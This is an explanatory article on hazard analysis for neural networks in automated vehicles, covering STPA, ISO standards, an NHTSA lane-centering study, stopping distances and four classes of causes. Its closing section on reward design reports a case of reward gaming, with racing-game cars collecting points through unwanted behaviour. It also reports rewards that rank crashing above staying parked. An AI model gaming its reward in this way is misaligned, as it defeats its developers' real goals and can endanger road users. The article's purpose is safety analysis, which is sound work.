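# Why neural networks fail in automated driving: design-time and runtime causes in hazard analysis

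## Basic terms of hazard analysis for automated driving

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm and why, ideally before anyone uses it. For an automated vehicle, the analysis produces a list of causal factors, which are the conditions and events that help explain how the vehicle could give an unsafe command, such as braking hard on a clear road, or fail to give a necessary one. Neural networks make this list harder to write because a network can produce a dangerous output even when every part of the vehicle works as designed. Analysts can sort the causes into inadequate design, inadequate off-line procedures such as poor training content, inadequate on-line procedures for faults and foreseeable events, and events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

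### Where the networks sit

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Many automated vehicles run their driving software in stages. Perception turns the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, which might include a cyclist twenty metres ahead, a lane marking or a red light. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and a speed, which simpler control software converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. Perception relies heavily on neural networks. Prediction often does too, and planning may combine a network with hand-written rules.

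Some developers replace the stages with one end-to-end model, a network that takes in sensor data and returns a path or commands. The main difference for the analyst is that a staged system produces intermediate results, such as a list of detected objects, that engineers can check separately, while an end-to-end model may produce few or none.

Training takes place before the vehicle drives. Engineers collect examples, people or other software label them with the right answer, and a training program gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the labels. The engineers then test the network on examples they kept out of training. In operation, the weights normally stay fixed, and the vehicle's computer applies them to each new image. If the training data contained no overturned lorries, the network will not learn about them when the vehicle encounters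 one. Engineers have to retrain the network and install the new version.

### Levels of automation and their limits

How important the network is depends on how the driver and the system divide the work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task, including watching the road. A Level 3 system still needs a user who is ready to take over. A Level 4 system must cope without one, though only in limited conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. If a Level 2 system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may therefore still catch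 the error, whereas a Level 4 system has to catch it itself.

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the specific conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to function. These may concern place, time or weather, and they also include the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and the range of its sensors. An ODD might consist of mapped motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres per hour.

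When the vehicle leaves its ODD, or ice blocks a sensor, the driver or the system must either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which ISO defines as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. For an automated car, this normally means a stable stop, on the hard shoulder if there is one. Stopping in a live traffic lane reduces the risk much less, so the choice of stopping place needs its own analysis.

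### Losses, hazards and causal factors

Hazard analysis needs more precise terms than the everyday words "danger", "accident" and "cause". In their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as harm to anything stakeholders value, such as life, property, the environment, a mission or a reputation. (Machine-learning engineers use "loss" in an unrelated sense, for the measure of error that training reduces.) A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough.

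Hazard analysis separates a hazard from the harm it can lead to because developers can control the hazard but not everything that turns it into harm. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot choose which way the wind blows. Similarly, the developers of an automated car can make it keep its distance from the lorry ahead, but they cannot control whether the lorry sheds its load. Driving too close is the hazard, even though it can happen many times without causing harm.

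A hazard is also defined at the level of the whole vehicle. Brake failure and a network classifying a cyclist as a signpost are both possible causes of a hazard. The hazard in both cases is that the vehicle comes too close to another road user. According to Leveson and Thomas, beginners often confuse hazards with their causes. This is a problem because an analyst who starts from one broken component tends to overlook other ways the same hazard can arise. ISO 21448 defines a hazard slightly differently, as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, but it too places the hazard at the level of the vehicle.

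### The four steps of STPA

STPA treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a part has failed. The handbook's worked example is an airliner's wheel brakes, but the same steps work for a driverless taxi approaching a pedestrian crossing.

In the first step, the analysts define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, the losses are death or injury, and the hazard is that the taxi does not keep a safe distance from people. They then restate the hazard as a safety constraint, that the taxi must keep a safe distance from people.

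The second step is to model the system as a set of control loops. Each loop has a controller, which issues commands (control actions) to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a decision procedure and a process model, which is its internal picture of the situation. In the taxi, the planning software is the controller, the vehicle's motion is the controlled process, and the description of the road supplied by perception is the process model. A perception network is therefore part of the loop's feedback path. An end-to-end network also acts as the controller, with no clear boundary between the process model and the decision procedure.

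The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the taxi's brake command |
|---|---|
| Missing | The planner does not command braking while a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead |
| Given when it is unsafe | The planner commands hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
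| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner commands braking when the taxi can no longer stop before the crossing |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes while the taxi is still rolling towards the pedestrian |

Braking too weakly belongs to the second type because the planner gives the command but in the wrong amount. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim covers only the forms an unsafe command can take, not its causes.

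Two rules apply to the third step. First, the context must describe the true state of the road, so the analysts write "while a pedestrian is on the crossing" and leave "because the network missed the pedestrian" for later. Second, the analysts keep an entry even when a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. A remote operator might stop the taxi in time, but the developers would still want the planner to brake.

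In the fourth step, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The planner might fail to command braking because dirt covers the camera, because the training data included too few people with umbrellas, because the processor delivers its result late, or because nobody wrote a requirement for people who step back onto the crossing. A second group of scenarios covers safe commands that have no effect, such as when the planner commands braking but the taxi slides on ice. The analysts identify the causal factors in this step, which is also the hardest to finish when the control loop includes a neural network. Several researchers have therefore extended STPA for machine learning.

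Older hazard analysis methods have different starting points. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one component at a time, assume it fails, and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they look for deviations from the intended operation, such as too much, too little or too late, and then for the causes and effects of each.

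Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found, and more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because Leveson developed STPA, and the only support their handbook offers is a pointer to presentations at STPA workshops. A stronger argument for STPA is that the traditional methods are built around broken parts, so they have no obvious place for a part that works as built and still causes harm.

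### Harm with nothing broken

Such harm can also occur in systems without neural networks. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered contact with the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not include this. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, even though both it and the sensors worked as designed.

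A neural network used for perception introduces this kind of problem into a central part of driving. Its weights reflect whatever regularities the training examples contained, rather than a written definition of, say, a pedestrian. The network also returns an output for any image, including one unlike everything in its training data. It can output "no obstacle" for a person pushing a loaded bicycle even though the processor computes correctly and the memory holds the right weights, so a technician who inspected the car would find nothing to repair.

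Automotive standards use different terms for the two kinds of problem. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, according to FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated mobility. A cracked solder joint on a camera board is one example. Faults can occur in hardware or software, and they can be permanent, intermittent (they come and go) or transient (they occur once and disappear).

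A functional insufficiency is a weakness of specification or performance, and a system without any fault can have one. ISO gives the example of a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, so the vehicle cannot process the sign properly. Limited sensor range or computing power is an insufficiency of performance. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the error, perhaps a sign directly ahead of the car at a bend in the road.

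A triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, and that element then produces a wrong output. Unless another element compensates, the vehicle as a whole behaves hazardously, and harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver. In this example, harm occurs only if one condition makes the system steer wrongly, a second prevents the camera from detecting an inattentive driver, and the driver is in fact inattentive.

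Faults and functional insufficiencies need different remedies. A second computer protects against a fault in the first, but if both run the same network on the same image, they return the same wrong answer and the insufficiency remains. The border between the two categories is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults that come from the way people specified or built the system, but treats them separately because the countermeasures differ.

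### The standards and their current status

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It is based on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* explicitly excludes the systems' nominal performance from its scope. Another standard therefore covers how well a perception network recognises pedestrians when it is not malfunctioning.

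*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) fills that gap for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, from Level 1 to Level 5. It covers functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep at Level 2. ISO 26262 covers faults, and a separate cybersecurity standard covers deliberate attacks on the vehicle's software.

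Neither document covers data sets or training in detail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both to AI components. It adds a model of the errors specific to such components and their causes, a safety life cycle that runs from requirements to operation, and guidance on data, testing and safety analysis. It leaves the hazard analysis of the vehicle to the other standards, although an annex contains an STPA example. It sets few fixed thresholds because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too changeable for detailed requirements. Instead, ISO asks developers to build a safety argument for each project.

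All three documents are under revision. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft to replace Part 8, which covers supporting processes. ISO 21448 is in its first edition, published in 2022, and ISO began studying a working draft of the revision in July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered a new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which is to define the vocabulary for a series of full international standards on AI safety in road vehicles. A standards catalogue still lists the April 2021 edition of J3016, which defines SAE's levels, as current.

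## How a causal factor list is made and how it divides the causes

In the fourth step of STPA, the analysts follow the control loop element by element and ask what could go wrong at each one to produce the unsafe control action. To avoid relying on memory alone, they try each of a list of guide words, which are short prompts such as "feedback missing" or "actuation delayed", on every element. They list every answer that makes sense for the system as a causal factor.

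### A walk round the control loop

In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a neural network detects pedestrians in the camera images, and braking software uses the result to decide whether to brake. The unsafe control action in this example is that the software gives no brake command while a pedestrian is in the car's path.

The analysts start with the controller, meaning the braking software and the computer that runs it. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024), which applies STPA to the psychological effects of automated vehicles on people, gives the method's four explanations for an unsafe command: the controller fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, it receives an unsafe input, or its process model is wrong. In the emergency brake, the computer might crash, a rule in the software might suppress braking above a certain speed, or another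 system might send a signal that switches emergency braking off. The software might also work correctly but use a description of the road that is missing a pedestrian.

If the description is wrong, the analysts trace the feedback path backward to look for possible causes. The camera might point slightly too high, the images might arrive late because other data overload the car's wiring, or a cable might lose contact whenever the car vibrates. The detection network is also on this path, and it might miss a person whom a human driver would see at once. The analysts then check whether each possible cause would leave the brakes off. A single lost image probably would not, because the next one arrives a fraction of a second later. A camera that points too high could keep causing the same error until somebody corrects its angle.

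The actuators, which turn the command into braking, matter only when a correct command has no effect, perhaps because a valve sticks or another system commands acceleration at the same moment. The analysts finish with the surroundings, which can affect any part of the loop. For example, low sun can blind the camera, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt a signal.

The number of guide words varies. *Proposal of STPA Guide Words Based on Automation Human Factors* (Nagai, 2017), a Japanese workshop talk, places eleven around the control loop, while Hitachi (2024) used fifteen to analyse warehouse automation. Nagai, an engineer at Hitachi, considered the standard guide words too general. He argued that what analysts find with them depends on their skill, and that few engineers know enough about human factors to find the causes that arise when a person supervises an automated system.

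Nagai's solution was to rewrite the guide words in layers. "Inadequate feedback" becomes inadequate information for the operator in any automated machine, and then inadequate information for the driver in a driver assistance system. He tried the rewritten words on a missing collision warning and found causes that included a manufacturer misdescribing what the system can do and a driver whose skills have declined. Because Nagai worked this single example himself, it shows little about how well the method would work for other analysts. The same idea of writing guide words for one kind of component also applies to neural networks.

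### NHTSA's lane-centering analysis

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sponsored a much larger application of these methods. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) combines HAZOP, FMEA and STPA to analyse a generic system that steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. It covers automation levels 1 to 5.

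They began with HAZOP, listing 24 functions of the system, such as detecting the left lane marking and calculating the steering torque needed to return the car to its intended path. They then applied seven guide words to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested and locked function. For the torque calculation, "incorrect direction" means that the controller calculates the required torque but applies it in the wrong direction, which could steer the car out of its lane.

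This produced 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to at least one of five vehicle-level hazards. The 113 include six malfunctions of the driver alert, which Becker and colleagues list for completeness but leave out of the rest of the hazard analysis. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guidance page on autonomous systems, notes that this use of HAZOP focuses more on component malfunctions than on the vehicle's behaviour.

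For the STPA, Becker and colleagues examined six control actions, three by the lane-centering computer and three by the driver, and described the context of each with a few variables. The two variables for the steering command were whether it would move the car towards or away from its intended path, and whether other systems were requesting a movement to one side, the other, both or neither. They applied six guide words to each of the eight combinations and merged overlapping results with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical statements. This left 11 unsafe control actions for the steering command and 48 for the whole system.

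In the last stage, Becker and colleagues searched for causes. They found 17 guide words for causal factors in the STPA literature, expanded these to 26, and applied them to the components and connections in their control diagram. This gave 1,005 distinct causal factors. Of these, 656 could lead to an unsafe steering command, 607 could lead to the system switching on or off at the wrong time, and many could do both. The table groups the published counts by place in the control loop.

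| Place or type of cause | Causal factors |
|---|---|
| External disturbances, such as vibration or moisture | 312 |
| Hazardous interaction with other components of the vehicle | 289 |
| Signal from sensor to controller | 156 |
| Sensors and their measurements | 75 |
| Power supply | 40 |
| Signal from controller to actuator | 40 |
| Software error | 29 |
| Process model or calibration | 27 |
| Actuators and the delivery of their action | 22 |
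| Controller hardware | 9 |
| Control input from outside the system | 6 |

These numbers do not measure likelihood or importance. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) divide "external disturbances" into eight or more causes, including cosmic rays, extreme temperatures and organic growth, and repeat them for each kind of component and connection. A design with more connectors would therefore have a longer list even if it were no more dangerous. For the controller, the appendices divide software error into only two causes, an inadequate control algorithm and flaws in the code. Software errors and faulty process models make up 56 of the 1,005 causal factors, or less than 6 per cent.

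The largest group in a causal factor list may not cause the most problems on the road. For example, NHTSA reviewed twelve complaints from car owners about lane-keeping or lane-centering systems, and most of those that suggested a cause suggested the software algorithm. Twelve complaints are a tiny sample, though, and the owners may not have understood how the system worked.

The analysis also leaves out most of what can go wrong in a neural network. Becker and colleagues covered malfunctioning electronics and excluded perception failures that occur when the electronics work correctly, such as those caused by poor lighting. Their list of malfunctions includes a failure to detect a lane marking, but they looked for causes such as faulty sensors and broken connections. The list would not cover a network classifying a strip of fresh tar as a lane marking.

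They state that a separate analysis has to cover such cases. ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), suggests STPA for this analysis as well. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* extends STPA for this purpose and relates its terms to the standard's triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies.

### The danger of a checklist

A list of a thousand separate causes can also encourage people to treat the causes of accidents as a checklist. Leveson came to see this problem in the term "causal factors", which she used in her 2011 textbook. In *Why STPA Moved from Hazard Causal Factors to Loss Scenarios*, a 2025 article for the Japanese embedded-systems association JASA, Kanemoto recalls her saying in 2015 that the term had been a mistake for this reason. In response, Japanese specialists renamed their prompts from "guide words" to "hint words".

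The *STPA Handbook* now asks for loss scenarios, which describe how factors combine to produce a loss. In a passage that Kanemoto quotes, the handbook warns against separately listing factors such as a failed wheel speed sensor, delayed feedback and a loss of power. Analysts who do this can miss how the factors interact, and the result is essentially an FMEA.

The warning applies only partly to the lane-centering analysis. Becker and colleagues trace every causal factor to at least one unsafe control action, so each keeps some of its context. In one of their examples, the stability control and the lane-centering computer both work, but the computer steers too much because it does not allow for the slight turn caused when the stability control brakes individual wheels. However, an entry for a loose cable does not show what else must go wrong before the car leaves its lane. A causal factor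 list is therefore most useful as a starting point for writing scenarios.

### Four classes of causes

The guide words described so far sort causes mainly by their place in the control loop. This helps a technician find a fault in a particular car, but it is less useful for a neural network because many different causes appear in the same place. Mislabelled training images, a goal that no camera could meet and an overheated processor can all produce the same wrong output from the same box in the diagram. A cause's place in the loop is also little guide to its origin. NHTSA's appendices, for instance, put manufacturing defects under external disturbances, next to vibration and cosmic rays.

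The guide word for software error is more relevant, since it covers flaws in the algorithm's "creation, modification, or adaptation". For a neural network, analysts can expand this phrase into four classes based on when causes arise: inadequate design, inadequate off-line procedures, inadequate on-line procedures and unforeseeable events. NHTSA and Nagai do not use these headings, but their guide words cover many of the same causes.

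Inadequate design covers decisions about what the vehicle must do and what equipment it has to do it. The goals may be unrealistic, for example if the ODD includes conditions in which the sensors cannot detect people. A requirement may be missing, or the list of objects the network must recognise may omit wheelchair users. The computer may be too slow for the car's speed. The architecture may allow one network to prevent the car from braking when nothing checks that network's output.

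Inadequate off-line procedures are flaws in the work people do on the network outside operation, from collecting data to retraining. The training images may contain too few examples of an important situation, or the labels may be wrong. Testers may use images that closely resemble the training images and so overestimate how well the network performs. A retrained network may miss objects that the previous version detected.

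*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) sorts the weaknesses of perception networks into four groups. Two of them, data preparation and network evaluation, largely belong in this class. *Safety and Risk Analysis and Evaluation Methods for DNN Systems* (Kaneko, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) connects the safety analysis of the whole system with the development of its deep neural network (DNN), so that developers can improve the network repeatedly.

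Inadequate on-line procedures are flaws in how the system detects and handles problems while driving. The problem may be a system fault, such as a memory error, or a foreseeable event, such as fog, glare or a driver who falls asleep at Level 2. Engineers cannot prevent low sun, but they can make the car slow down when it detects that the camera is overexposed. A procedure may be missing, react too late, or depend on the part that has failed.

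An event is unforeseeable if the analysts could not reasonably have listed it with the knowledge available at design time. If the team missed an event that other manufacturers had already reported, or that a competent analyst would have found with ordinary guide words, the cause belongs in another class. Once an unforeseeable event has happened and become known, later analyses have to treat it as foreseeable.

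The first two classes contain design-time causes and the other two contain runtime causes. None of the four covers deliberate attack, although NHTSA's guide words include a "malicious intruder" who interferes with control inputs or communications.

### How to sort a cause

The analyst classifies each cause by when it entered the system and who could have removed it. The time of the harm is of little use for this because almost all harm occurs while the vehicle is driving. For example, if a labeller left a cyclist unmarked two years before a crash, the cause belongs to the off-line procedures.

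Asking who could have removed the cause is useful when the same weakness could have several origins. Suppose a network misses pedestrians at night because its training set contains few night images. If the ODD included night driving from the start and the data team did not collect the images, the cause is an inadequate off-line procedure. If the data team prepared the network for daylight, as specified, and managers later extended the ODD to night driving without new training, the cause is inadequate design. The data team has to change its practice in the first case, and the managers have to change theirs in the second.

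Engineers write on-line procedures before the car goes on sale, so a strict reading of the first question would class every inadequate procedure as a design cause. To keep the classes separate, the analyst looks at the fault or event that the procedure was meant to handle. For example, a processor that overheats during a trip creates a new problem that the car has to respond to while driving.

Training gaps are harder to distinguish from foreseeable events. A pedestrian with an umbrella is part of normal traffic, and the network should recognise one without special help. If it cannot, the cause is a training gap that the data team could have removed. Strong glare is a foreseeable event. It can destroy information in the image that no amount of training will recover, so the engineers who design the car's monitoring have to provide a response. Some causes still fit two classes, especially in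 real crashes.

The following table applies the rule to the emergency brake. In every row, the software gives no brake command although a pedestrian is in the car's path. The causes are invented examples.

| Cause | Class | Who could remove it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has to detect pedestrians on unlit roads, but its only sensor is a camera that records too little light there | Inadequate design: unrealistic goal | Those who set the ODD and chose the sensors | Limit the function to lit roads or add a thermal camera |
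| The requirements mention only people on marked crossings, so the software filters out people elsewhere | Inadequate design: missing requirement | Requirements engineers | Extend the requirement to anyone in the car's path and change the software |
| The training images show too few people with umbrellas | Inadequate off-line procedures: training content | Data team | Collect and label more examples, retrain and test on them separately |
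| Labellers skipped people half hidden by parked cars | Inadequate off-line procedures: labelling | Labelling supervisor | Change the instructions, correct the labels and retrain |
| The test report gives one average miss rate, which hides a high rate for children | Inadequate off-line procedures: validation | Test team | Report results by group and set a limit for each |
| The processor overheats and keeps sending its last result, "no pedestrian" | Inadequate on-line procedures: system fault | Engineers responsible for the onboard computer | Add a time to each result, reject old results, and warn the driver or stop the car |
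| Low sun blinds the camera, and the software treats the empty result as a clear road | Inadequate on-line procedures: foreseeable event | Engineers responsible for onboard monitoring | Detect the glare, slow down and use another sensor |
| A wearable rain shelter, first sold after the car's release, hides the outline of the person inside it | Unforeseeable event | Nobody at design time; the manufacturer after the first reports | Add a detector for any solid object in the path, collect reports and retrain |

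The last row is debatable. Nobody could have listed this particular product, but an analyst might have listed clothing that hides a person's outline. So whether an event counts as foreseeable depends partly on how broadly the analyst describes it.

The third column names the people who can remove a cause, who are not necessarily to blame for it. The data team may have collected too few images because the schedule left no time for more. Leveson makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger in textbook passages that JASA reproduces. If the search for causes had stopped at the failed seal, redesigning it would have left the political and economic pressure, the poor decisions and the weak reporting of problems in place. She argues that many of the same factors later contributed to the loss of Columbia, although the physical cause was quite different.

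Causes from different rows can also combine. Suppose a pedestrian with an umbrella crosses in front of a low sun. The training set contains few people with umbrellas, the glare removes much of the remaining detail, and the car has no procedure for detecting glare. Together, the umbrella and the glare leave the car without a brake command. An analyst who considers only one row at a time might judge each problem tolerable, because the network detects most people with umbrellas and most people in moderate glare.

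A single remedy may help with several causes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors and can compensate for the brittleness of individual networks and for detections that come and go between images. In the emergency brake, a lidar could help on unlit roads, in low sun and with the rain shelter. But if the software still waits for the camera network to confirm a pedestrian before it brakes, the lidar will not prevent any of these failures.

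## Inadequate design and unrealistic goals

Better training data would not undo design decisions that developers make before they collect any images. These decisions include setting the goal and the operational design domain (ODD), choosing the quantity that training optimises, and making the brakes wait for the camera network.

### Goals that the sensors cannot meet

Some goals conflict with physics, and a short calculation can reveal it. If a car travels at speed v, its brakes act after a delay t, and it then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

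d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 7 m/s² of braking, the second term is 400/14, or about 29 m. Each half second of delay adds 10 m, because the car keeps its full speed until the brakes act.

The braking figure is realistic for an emergency stop. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) gives 7 m/s² as the minimum that cars reach, even on wet roads. The delay is less certain. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports an assumed reaction time of 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) uses 1 second, because perception may take 0.4 seconds or less but the brakes also need time to respond. The last column of the table uses 3.4 m/s², the gentler braking that US road designers assume.

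| Speed | Braking only, 7 m/s² | With 0.5 s delay | With 1 s delay | 3.4 m/s² with 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 7 m | 12 m | 17 m | 20 m |
| 72 km/h | 29 m | 39 m | 49 m | 69 m |
| 108 km/h | 64 m | 79 m | 94 m | 147 m |
| 130 km/h | 93 m | 111 m | 129 m | 210 m |

The car has to detect an obstacle from at least its stopping distance away. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), which describes driverless racing cars, sets a target of 130 to 150 m for object detection. With a range of 130 m, a road car at 130 km/h could just stop in an emergency if there were a one-second delay before braking. Gentler braking would need another 80 m, so the car could not meet a goal of stopping gently for any obstacle at that speed.

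A detection range that holds for cars may also not hold for people. Suppose a camera network detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at 40 m. At 72 km/h, that is barely enough distance to stop if braking starts after half a second, and about 9 m too short if it starts after one second. Training might extend the range a little, but only to distances at which the camera still records enough detail.

The detection range a car needs also depends on the manoeuvre. At 300 km/h, a racing car that brakes at 14 m/s² needs about 250 m to stop, far more than the detection target. The target is shorter because the car can steer round the obstacle instead. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* calculates that this takes about 100 m, plus 17 m if detection takes 200 milliseconds. A road car with oncoming traffic on one side and a wall on the other cannot steer round the obstacle.

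### ODDs that are too wide or too vague

An ODD is too wide if it includes conditions in which this calculation fails, such as unlit roads at full speed. The calculation also fails on ice, because the braking distance doubles when the friction between tyre and road halves.

Developers need numbers in the operational design domain (ODD) to calculate the sensor range a car needs. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a simple ODD: a one-way road with a stationary object at the end, dry asphalt and clear weather. The paper also specifies a speed of 50 km/h, a response time of one second and braking of 5 m/s², and requires the sensors' range to exceed the braking distance. These figures give a stopping distance of about 33 m. If the ODD specified only "urban roads in good weather", two engineers could calculate different distances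 that both fit it.

The usual remedy is a narrower ODD, which makes the car less useful. Even within a narrow ODD, a goal can be impossible to meet at normal speed. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions* examines an automated vehicle passing a large parked camper van on a street with a 50 km/h limit. If the vehicle must be able to stop for a pedestrian who might step out from behind the van, it has to start slowing about 20 m before the van and briefly drive at less than 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. Few passengers or following drivers would tolerate that at every parked van. Developers therefore have to decide and document which hidden pedestrians the car must allow for and how fast those pedestrians might move.

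### AI parts rated as not safety-relevant

Some design errors arise when developers decide which parts to analyse. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event by the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation) and how easily people can control the outcome. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or a rating of QM (quality management) if normal quality procedures are enough. Some developers conclude that a part rated QM needs no further safety analysis.

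In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) call this a mistake. The rating covers only malfunctions, but an AI component can cause harm without malfunctioning. Their example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at moderate speeds on divided highways with clear lane markings. Perception software decides whether the car is inside this operational design domain (ODD). If the software wrongly decides that the car is inside it, the function switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel on a road that still needs manual steering.

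Abbaspour and colleagues rated unintended activation as QM because a Level 2 driver remains responsible for the car. In a separate analysis of functional insufficiencies, they still found a possible hazard that could cause severe injuries but that drivers could normally control. In ISO's table, this combination gives QM only if exposure is low or very low; medium exposure gives ASIL A and high exposure gives ASIL B. The QM rating therefore depends partly on an estimate of how often the car meets such situations.

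They traced the hazard to a possible learning problem in the perception software and added a requirement to confirm the ODD with different kinds of sensing. They assumed the remaining risk was too high without measuring it, so the example shows only that a QM part can contribute to a hazard. If the car meets the new requirement by allowing hands-off driving only when its confidence in the ODD is very high, the function will often be unavailable on roads where it would have been safe.

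### Requirements that nobody can state exactly

Even with a realistic goal and a clear ODD, developers may be unable to say exactly what the network should do. ISO 26262 assumed that engineers could specify a component's behaviour completely and check each stage of development against the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discuss the requirement "identify pedestrians". Nobody has a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so the training set has to replace part of the specification, which is then incomplete wherever the set has gaps.

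Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications. For example, a rule that pedestrians are always less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall would let the software reject taller detections as false. Such rules need care, because this one would also reject a street performer on stilts.

Another approach is to leave "pedestrian" or "vehicle" loosely defined but set an exact limit on the errors that matter. *The missing link* (2021) does this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car should brake comfortably and stop 4 m behind it. If the network briefly fails to detect the vehicle, the car stops braking and later has to brake harder. The interruption becomes hazardous when the remaining distance is less than v²/(2a), where a is now the strongest braking available. In the situation studied, this happens when the network misses the vehicle in five images at ten images per second.

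Testers can check a limit of five images, and it is more informative than an average miss rate. A network that misses one image in a hundred may be harmless if the misses are scattered, but dangerous if they come in a row. However, the limit applies to only one situation, so developers have to repeat the derivation for other speeds, road users and manoeuvres. They can still overlook a situation.

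### How a loss or reward encodes the goal

A training program adjusts a network's weights to improve a number. It does not use the written requirements, so whoever defines that number sets the network's goal in practice.

Many end-to-end models learn by imitating recorded human driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as minimising

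(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

Here oᵢ is an observation, such as a set of camera images, yᵢ is what the human driver did next, π(oᵢ) is the network's output, and the loss L measures the difference between π(oᵢ) and yᵢ. The program averages this loss over N examples. Anything L leaves out has no effect on training. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally far from the human driver's path even though one is smooth and the other includes needless hard braking.

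The loss function can also affect when a car brakes. At some places, drivers sometimes stop and sometimes continue. *Beyond Planning* (2026) explains that a loss that penalises errors in both directions equally pushes the network towards a compromise between stopping and continuing, so the brake command comes late. It proposes an asymmetric loss, which penalises errors in one direction more heavily.

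In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives points called rewards. Training increases the total reward it can expect. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses three points in a crash. If it crashes after 5 km, it finishes with two points, while a parked car has none, so the reward ranks the crash above staying parked.

By the same arithmetic, a car that earns one point per kilometre scores the same as a parked car when its average distance between crashes, in kilometres, equals the crash penalty in points. With a three-point penalty, driving scores higher than staying parked if the car averages more than 3 km between crashes. Raising that threshold to 100,000 km would require a penalty of 100,000 points.

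### Published driving rewards up to 2021

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of reasoning to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten in detail, mostly with information from the papers' authors, and developed eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while the other four warn of possible problems.

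| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward prescribe how to drive instead of measuring results? | 13 of 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding a position near the lane centre |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the comparison ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate more risk than people would? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
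| Can the car collect points through unwanted behaviour? | In a racing game, cars stayed near the track centre instead of taking the best line |
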